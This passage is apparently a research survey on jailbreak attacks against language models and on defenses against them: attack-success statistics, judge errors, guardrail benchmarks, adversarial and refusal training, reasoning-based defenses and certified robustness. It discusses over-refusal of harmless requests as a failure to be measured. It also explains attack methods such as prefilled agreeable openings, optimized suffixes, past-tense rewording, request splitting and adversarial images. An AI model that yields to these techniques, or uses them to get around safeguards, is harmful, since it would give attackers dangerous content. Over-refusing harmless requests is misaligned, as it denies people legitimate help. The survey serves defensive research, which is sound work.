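An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests after 100 tries each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

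*Escaping Alignment* (2026) used a judge called Granite Guardian to score 12 million responses to 400 prompts. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the successes the judge reported were false, and these false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 independent tries per prompt would produce at least one false success on about 76% of prompts.

Real successes also accumulate with repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges reported a success. With 100 answers per request, phrase matching reported a success on every request, a fine-tuned classifier on 80%, and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated 42%, by an informal standard. Phrase matching was therefore probably wrong on more than half of the requests, but a single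 refusal from this model was still poor evidence that it would keep refusing.

The formula also fails if the success rate used in it is an average over different requests. Suppose two test sets both have an average success rate of 1% per try. In the first, every request has a 1% chance, so about 63% of requests succeed at least once in 100 tries. In the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, so only 1% of requests succeed at least once in 100 tries.

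Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this spread from a small number of tries. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $U_n$ is the share of requests that have not succeeded after $n$ tries, then for a larger number $N$

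$$U_N \approx U_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is small if many requests are very hard. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and 30% of requests unbroken after 100 tries, about 12% would remain unbroken after 1,000. The method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries from 100 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

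The beta distribution does not always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely did, and many never succeeded in 100 tries. The paper added a separate group of requests with no chance of success, but the fit was still poor.

Tries on a single request can also depend on each other. If a model always picks its most probable next token, it should give the same answer every time, so 100 identical tries are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from earlier answers can raise the chance of success with later tries. A provider that notices thousands of similar requests can block the attacker, which lowers that chance to zero.

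Researchers also combine repeated tries in different ways. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two rules. One counts a request as broken if any try succeeds, and the other counts it only if all tries do. If each of five independent tries has a 50% chance of success, the request counts as broken 97% of the time under the first rule and 3% under the second. The first rule suits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, while the second shows whether a prompt works reliably. Chouldechova and colleagues compare mixing such figures to judging a new medicine by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

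### Over-refusal

Image defenses often reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The corresponding problem for a language model is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless, as Rando and colleagues note. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good defense unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the model refuses.

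The most common test of over-refusal, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. In the results that Beyer and colleagues re-examined, o1 responded properly to about 232 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues add that many developers of defenses test only general ability, and such tests probably contain few prompts that a cautious model would wrongly refuse.

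### Guardrails on unseen prompts

Guardrails are separate classifiers that decide whether to let a request through, so they can refuse harmless requests as well as miss attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table shows results for four of the guardrails, and its first two columns of figures cover all the prompts.

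| Guardrail | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, a higher score than seven of the ten guardrails Young tested.

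The drop on new prompts also needs careful interpretation, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A guardrail that lets most prompts through will score worse on the new set for that reason alone. The published percentages imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked about 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point drop came almost entirely from the higher share of harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard did perform worse on harmful prompts, blocking about 90% of the public ones but only 29–36% of the new ones.

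Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on public prompts or become too specialized in their style. The new prompts may also be harder, because Young wrote them to look like ordinary business or research questions. Some labels are debatable too. One new prompt, for example, asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail that allows it has arguably made no mistake.

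## Training against attacks, from image classifiers to refusal

Most image defenses added something to a classifier, such as a detector, a purification step or random noise, and attackers found ways around the addition. In adversarial training, the developer instead attacks the classifier throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Among defenses without a mathematical proof of robustness, this is the main one whose reported robustness held up under later attacks. Refusal training also teaches a model how to respond to hostile inputs, but it usually doesn't include attacking the model throughout training, which accounted for most of adversarial training's success.

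### The objective and its record

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead minimized the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Neither the attacker's inner maximization nor the developer's outer minimization can be solved exactly, so training alternates between them. For each batch of pictures, PGD searches for a damaging change $\delta$ while the weights stay fixed. An ordinary weight update then lowers the loss on the altered pictures. Danskin's theorem justifies treating $\delta$ as a constant in that update, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the maximizing $\delta$. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's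 conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with seven PGD steps per picture at the 8/255 limit labeled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Later testers started from about 47% for the published network, and AutoAttack lowered that only to 44%.

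Athalye and colleagues found that their attacks sometimes succeeded but did not contradict the developers' claims. The developers had already tested for all five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The trained network has an ordinary structure, so an attacker can compute its true gradients and has no extra component to bypass.

The method also benefits from scale. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples. It kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255.

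### Cost, accuracy and the trained threat model

Every PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training with $N$ steps typically takes about $N$ times as long as usual. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) puts the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 at more than 80 hours. General techniques for faster training reduced this to 69 minutes.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network would have reached 95.2% accuracy on them, about eight points more. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks with identical architectures, the average gap was 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it must keep the whole norm ball around each picture on the correct side, not just the picture itself.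 Some of their smallest networks could not learn such a boundary and gave every picture the same label.

The protection is largely limited to the threat model used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under such changes. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between those changes and a small shift and rotation, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on the worse of the two for each image raised it to 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both, which the training had not included.

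### A weak attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training would take much less computation with a one-step attack, but researchers had long believed that this did not work. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if the step began at a random point in the norm ball, but that small changes to the attack could ruin the result. The table shows how their CIFAR-10 networks performed against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at the 8/255 limit.

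| Attack used in training | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

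Wong and colleagues call the two failures catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this overfitting to gradient masking, which the network learns because masking is enough to defeat a one-step attack. A developer who tested these networks only with the attack used in training could easily have thought them robust.

A stronger attack does not always prevent this. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against gradient attacks under three limits. The network learned to ignore small pixel values, which gave real protection under one limit but left attacks under the other two with no gradient to follow. Gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about half.

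### What refusal training leaves out

In its simplest form, refusal training minimizes

$$\sum_{x \in D} -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x),$$

where $D$ is a collection of harmful prompts. Other versions reward good refusals instead of giving the model refusals to copy. If $D$ is fixed, the formula has an outer minimum but no inner maximum. Nobody searches, between one weight update and the next, for the wording that the current model handles worst.

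Adding known jailbreaks to $D$ does not restore that search. A developer who collects new jailbreaks after each release and trains the next model on them runs a kind of inner loop, but weeks or months pass between the attack and the update. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to "whack-a-mole".

Cascade adversarial training, an image defense from 2018, came close to this arrangement. It used strong adversarial examples made for one network, together with fresh one-step attacks, to train a second network. The second network was much less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, even though it faced image changes only about half as large. Those two networks differ in other ways too, but the gap is what one would expect if strong attacks on an earlier network are a poor substitute for strong attacks on the current one.

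### R2D2

The developers of R2D2 put the search back. *HarmBench* (2024), which also introduced the collection of harmful requests, describes how they did it. Building a single GCG suffix took about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to repeat at every update. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. Each of the 500 training rounds had three steps:

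1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations, which help the model stay useful.

For an attack prompt $x$ with target opening $t$, the update lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x).$$

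The first makes the agreeable opening less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. Training reset a fifth of the pool every 50 rounds to keep the attacks varied.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks that do not resemble GCG, including PAIR. Training R2D2 took 16 hours on eight data-center GPUs. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, and a comparable model scored 6.5.

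The search used in this training was fairly weak. The 500 rounds contain 20,000 GCG steps, or about 111 for each place in the pool, while a single ordinary GCG attack takes 500 steps. The search also targeted only a fixed opening, so the model could satisfy the first loss by avoiding that opening, even if it might still give other harmful answers.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts containing an example of a harmful answer. When they combined such a prompt with a random search over suffixes, the attack succeeded on all 50 of their requests. The best earlier success rate, measured on a different set of requests, was 61%. R2D2 had thus learned to resist one kind of attack, much as Tramèr and Boneh's classifier had learned to resist small pixel changes but not rotations.

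### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Andriushchenko and colleagues also achieved 100% success against leading 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had only their developers' usual safety training. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request. When they could see a model's output token probabilities, they used random search to look for a suffix that made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the response.

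Attacking most of the Claude models required no search. Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's answer, so the attackers supplied an agreeable opening and the model continued from there. GPT-4 judged all the results, and when the researchers read the answers, they found many false positives for Claude 2.1. Even with a perfect judge, 50 successes out of 50 would only show that the true success rate is above about 93%, but no plausible correction would show these models to be robust.

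The success of prefilled answers suggests that safety training mainly changed how an answer begins. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing models before and after safety training, and found that the models' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. A model without safety training also became much safer when the researchers made its answer start with a refusal. Such training does little to stop an answer that has already begun to comply with a request.

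Models of that time also refused less often when a request was simply changed to the past tense, as if asking how people used to do something. Zaremba and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's o1 models together with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. When they read the answers, they found many cases ambiguous. A question about the past can be a legitimate history question, so part of the increase may not be a failure of refusal.

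### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models resist many of these old prompts but not attacks tailored to the models themselves. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested five open-weight models with fixed jailbreak templates and then with an attacker model trained from scratch against each one with reinforcement learning. It also tested a defense, activation consistency training, which trains a model to have similar internal activations whether or not a jailbreak surrounds a request. The table gives attack success rates.

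| Model | Fixed templates, original model | Trained attacker, original model | Fixed templates, with the defense | Trained attacker, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-20B looks the most robust of the original models under fixed templates, but the trained attacker broke it about as often as the others. The ranking in the first column is therefore a poor guide to which model would best withstand a determined attacker.

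The low figures in the last column are promising, but they depend on how well the attacker learned. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning improves by repeating what worked, so it may learn little from a model that almost never complies. Another result shows signs of this problem. Against a related defense that trains on the model's responses instead of its activations, fixed templates succeeded on 51.0% of requests to Qwen3-1.7B. The trained attacker succeeded on only 36%, though it could write any prompt and should have done at least as well. Starting each attacker from one that had already succeeded against the original model would make the test harder.

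An average can also hide uneven protection. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. Reinforcement learning for safety raised that amount most for requests involving expert advice and disinformation, and much less for some other kinds of harm.

### Searching in embeddings and with other models

Developers can avoid GCG's slow search over tokens by changing the embeddings directly, which brings the training problem close to the one for images:

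$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta, E(x)+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ grows as a refusal becomes less likely. Latent adversarial training, a closely related method, applies the changes to the model's inner layers.

Both versions have a clearly defined inner maximum, but the threat model doesn't match any real attacker. A small ball around a request's embeddings contains few if any real rewordings of the request, and no conversation that leads up to it over several messages. Training inside the ball might still help against attacks outside it, but the results for latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B are discouraging, because human testers broke the trained model far more often than automated attacks did.

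Automated red teaming does not limit attacks to a ball of small perturbations. An attacking model writes prompts against the current version of the defended model, and the developer trains the defended model on those that succeed. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is an example. This is the closest counterpart to adversarial training because it also searches for attacks on the current model and updates the model against them. It also carries the same risk if the attack used in training is weak. A model can learn to resist the kinds of prompts one attacker tends to write, so the final test should use different attackers from those used in training.

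### Refusing by reasoning about a policy

Another approach is to have the model reason before it decides whether to refuse. OpenAI trained its o1 models to recall the company's written safety policies and work out how they apply to a request. In principle, a model that applies a rule could handle wordings that weren't in its training data.

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made them more robust, without training them on the attacks. Most of their tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer "42". As reasoning increased, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero. The same happened for instructions hidden in web pages. More reasoning also helped against attacks on embeddings,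 although attacks with enough optimized embeddings still succeeded at every level of reasoning tested.

On harmful requests, more reasoning improved the models' scores against 35 known jailbreaks, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of the answers to each request. It made little difference when an attacking model could rewrite the request and try again, because the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the judge, since the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request and the judge still counted a harmless general answer as a success. This test is therefore weak evidence for or against more reasoning as a defense.

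They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
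| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The number of attempts doubled from the lowest level to the highest. With only 20 successes per level, that difference is about twice its standard error if attempts succeed independently, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The middle three levels are indistinguishable. Even if the difference is real, needing 23 attempts instead of 11 does not hinder an attacker much.

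Reasoning also gives attackers new targets. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened models' reasoning and left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable, though developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that smaller open-weight models also benefit from longer reasoning when the attacker sees only the final answer. When the attacker could see the reasoning, however, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, because it gave forbidden content more places to appear.

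Other attacks disguise a harmful goal as a series of legitimate reasoning steps. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports that two of these, CoT-Hijacking and SEAL, succeeded 100% of the time on unprotected reasoning models. A defense called Goal Priority cut the success rate of a third attack, Mousetrap, to 1%, but CoT-Hijacking still succeeded 85% of the time. Some of the models that the trained attacker broke 88% to 100% of the time were also reasoning models, so the ability to reason does not by itself protect a model.

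*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning helps only if a model can already follow instructions on the altered input. The paper started from a result on images optimized to fool another company's model. These images fooled a version of o1 about 46% of the time, and the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

They then attacked three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They used PGD to alter a picture containing an insult so that the model would repeat the insult. They compared the attack's loss with and without an instruction to ignore text in the picture. A higher loss means the attacker is further from succeeding.

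| Adversarial training of the model | Loss after 300 steps, no instruction | Loss after 300 steps, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. The results are averages of two runs, and the models differ in more than their robustness. But a larger reasoning model showed the same pattern, gaining little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. On this evidence, reasoning adds to the protection that adversarial training provides but can't replace that training.

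Commercial models still lack that protection for images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image encoders and sent the altered pictures to six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Refusal training does not help here, because the model misperceives the picture and then correctly applies its policy to what it perceives.

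## Where the comparison between images and language fails

Adversarial training works for images partly because the norm ball defines exactly which changes the training attack has to search. Nobody has defined a comparable set for harmful requests. Rando and colleagues list this as one of several ways problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved to language models. Their paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* in 2025, but by 2026 they had changed the title to state that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". In the text they are more cautious than in the new title, and accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack.

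Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and asked researchers to study smaller problems with measurable results. They published their argument in February 2025 and promised to check it against events a year or more later. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have done so, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Rando and colleagues. The main objections come from the two papers themselves.

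### The four premises applied to text

A robustness claim depends on a threat model that fits the use, a correct judgment of whether an attack succeeded, representative test cases and a strong search for attacks. Each is harder to achieve for text than for images, and the reasons differ.

Vision researchers limited how attackers could change a picture because the correct label depends on what the picture shows. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right, so the permitted changes had to keep the cat recognizable. Rando and colleagues point out that instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was, so there is no similar reason to limit the prompt. Attackers can use role-play, very long inputs or a series of messages. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model. An attacker gains nothing by making their own copy of an image classifier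 inaccurate, but retraining a language model can give them dangerous information.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder for language models than for image classifiers because harm has no formal definition and people disagree about it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that automated judges add errors of their own. The choice of test cases can also produce a score that mixes developers' design choices with weakness under attack. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count copying protected text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models copy text with or without an attack.

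In discussing how well attacks search for jailbreaks, both papers relied on evidence from 2024 that people found jailbreaks that automated attacks missed. That evidence is now dated, because a stronger automated attack has since beaten the human testers against the circuit breakers defense. Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that few outsiders would re-test published defenses, because attacks on language models take so much computing power. That prediction was at least too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses within a year and smaller teams have since re-tested others.

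Outsiders still can't inspect most leading models, and companies change them without notice. In 2023, adversarial suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial ones, but some of the commercial models soon resisted them. Schwinn and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models improved or a filter now catches those suffixes. They propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for guaranteed periods. A developer testing its own model doesn't have this problem.

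Newer tools make results easier to compare. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) includes twelve attacks and seven datasets, makes results repeatable, and records the computation used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is meant to standardize the whole evaluation, because choices unrelated to the attacks could influence the results of earlier benchmarks. Neither tool can settle what counts as harm or which prompts an attacker may send.

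### Why a certificate needs a limit

The missing limit matters most for certificates, the proofs that no permitted change can alter a result. The method that scaled best for images is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture:

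$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ answers "cat" for every change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the straight-line length of the change, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof considers the classifier that would suit the attacker best. Changing the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The worst classifier consistent with $p$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and it still labels a share

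$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the moved copies "cat". With $p = 90\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 61%, so "cat" still wins. A change of length 0.75 could leave only 41%. The guarantee ends at 0.64.

The proof doesn't depend on the internals of $f$ or the attacker's method, so a better attack can't overturn it. In practice, a tester estimates $p$ from random samples, and the guarantee holds at a confidence level the tester chooses.

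On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Both radii are small, since changing every number in a 224 by 224 pixel color picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.

The radius becomes infinite only when $p = 1$, which means that $f$ gives practically every picture the same label. Text has the same problem, because with enough edits an attacker can turn any harmful prompt into any harmless one. A system that must refuse a harmful prompt after every possible edit therefore has to refuse everything, so a useful certificate must limit the edits it covers or guarantee something other than a refusal.

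### Certificates for prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers only attacks that add tokens to a prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The method deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, runs the filter on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method must reject the attack if the filter flags that request.

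The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92%, and 97% of harmless prompts passed with $d = 20$. A small classifier trained for the task scored higher on both measures.

How much the filter has to compute depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker adds a 20-token suffix, the filter has to check 21 versions of the prompt. If the attacker may scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in a 16-token request, the average length of the harmful requests, the filter has to check about 55 billion versions.

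The limit on length matters less than it seems, since a defender could cover suffixes of any length by checking every possible truncation of a prompt's end. The important assumption is that the original request remains in the prompt word for word and that the filter recognizes it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, as PAIR does.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, allow changes to existing tokens. Their system shows the model many random samples of $k$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens and takes a vote on whether to refuse. If the attacker changes $R$ tokens, a sample avoids all of them with probability

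$$q = \binom{n-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The model's answer can change only on samples that contain a changed token. If the model originally refused on a share $p$ of the samples, it still refuses on at least $p - (1-q)$, which is a majority when $p + q > 3/2$.

The condition that Cheng and colleagues print amounts to $p + q > 1$ for a choice between refusing and complying, which is too weak. For example, if a model refuses on every 10-token sample of a 20-token prompt, the printed condition certifies the refusal against 10 changed tokens. But only one sample in 184,756 avoids all ten, and the attacker might flip every other sample. Under the correct condition, even a perfect model needs more than half the samples to avoid the changed tokens ($q > 1/2$), so the attacker must control fewer than half the tokens. A 20-token suffix on a 16-token request already makes up more than half the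 prompt. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This measurement doesn't depend on the formula, but it doesn't certify robustness.

### Guarantees that depend on the attack

SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its certificate assumed that a jailbreak suffix always fails once $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that success declines gradually instead. Their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 is

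$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$" and estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. In their worked example, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and ten copies are enough for a certified success rate of 95% for the defense.

This is more realistic, but an average over known attacks can't support a guarantee for the next attack. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive the changes every time and the rest never do. The average survival rate is still 5%, but voting can't stop the suffixes that survive, and an attacker would choose those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense.

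Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each garbled copy before the model reads it. If one altered copy of an attack gets a refusal with probability $\alpha$, they prove that the majority of $N$ copies refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

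For 95% protection, $\alpha$ must be at least 89% with ten copies or 62% with a hundred. The value of $\alpha$ depends on the attack. If a fluent jailbreak survives in most copies, $\alpha$ is below one half, and adding more copies makes the attack more likely to succeed. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees protection only against attacks that the random changes usually break.

### Suppressing a behavior everywhere

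One objection to Rando and colleagues is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than robust classification. An image classifier has to label every input correctly, for example never labeling a cat "guacamole", whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input.

This asymmetry helps defenders. Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when the filter flags a single version of it, because hardly anyone would alter a harmless prompt to get it refused. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. Schwinn and colleagues add that a defender can read a language model's answer and block it, while an image classifier's answer is only a label that reveals little about an attack.

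Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, turn the idea into a theorem with no limit on the prompt at all. They consider a chatbot that should discuss only one subject, such as health. Besides the main model $L$, they train a small guide model $G$ on text about that subject alone. The system draws an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens from $L$ and accepts it only if

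$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. It tries up to $T$ times and then declines to answer. Each try can return $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so for every prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{system returns } y \mid x) \le T\,2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

The attacker can't influence the right-hand side, because the prompt is not an input to $G$. Suppose $G$ assigns a probability of about $2^{-10}$ to each token of a 100-token answer about tax fraud. With $k = 5$, the bound is $T \cdot 2^{-500}$.

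However, the bound covers one exact answer, and a harmful idea can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list them all, so they check a finite sample. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second could limit forbidden answers from its sample to about one a year by certifying a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ for each answer. That calculation works for a single answer, but with a thousand answers in the sample, the same bound would allow about 300 a year in total. The method also needs a narrow subject, because a general assistant's guide would have to learn chemistry, medicine and computer security, and would then give fairly high probability to many harmful answers.

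Rando and colleagues reply to the broader objection with the example of an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless parts. Suppose someone wants a dangerous ten-step procedure, and each step on its own is an ordinary question in a chemistry course. A model can answer all ten questions without writing the forbidden text. The developer could make the model refuse them, but then students would lose the answers too. Checking the whole conversation helps only until the attacker spreads the questions across several accounts or companies' models.

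Splitting a request requires knowing which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, which stops some attackers but not experts. The objection is therefore strongest for outputs that are forbidden in themselves, such as a secret key or a slur. For dangerous knowledge, whether an answer is harmful can depend on the other answers the attacker has, so the developer needs the context that is irrelevant according to the objection.

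### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Another objection is that developers are already making progress. The best evidence comes from strong attacks run on several models under the same conditions. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, for example, teams of agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios and the other six models in nearly all of them. The true failure rates may all be higher, but that doesn't erase such a large difference.

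Rando and colleagues distinguish progress on average from progress in the worst case and say the field has barely achieved the latter. The claim of no progress is too strong, because an attacker who needs many more attempts, or a much better attacking model, is worse off than before. Still, an attacker who succeeds in a third of scenarios is far from defeated. Weak tests, such as fixed jailbreak templates, can't support either conclusion.

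### A bounded problem for text

A third objection is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem. Rando and colleagues concede that researchers could have defined a similar problem for text, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose to study real attackers. On this view, the problems look harder now only because researchers stopped simplifying them.
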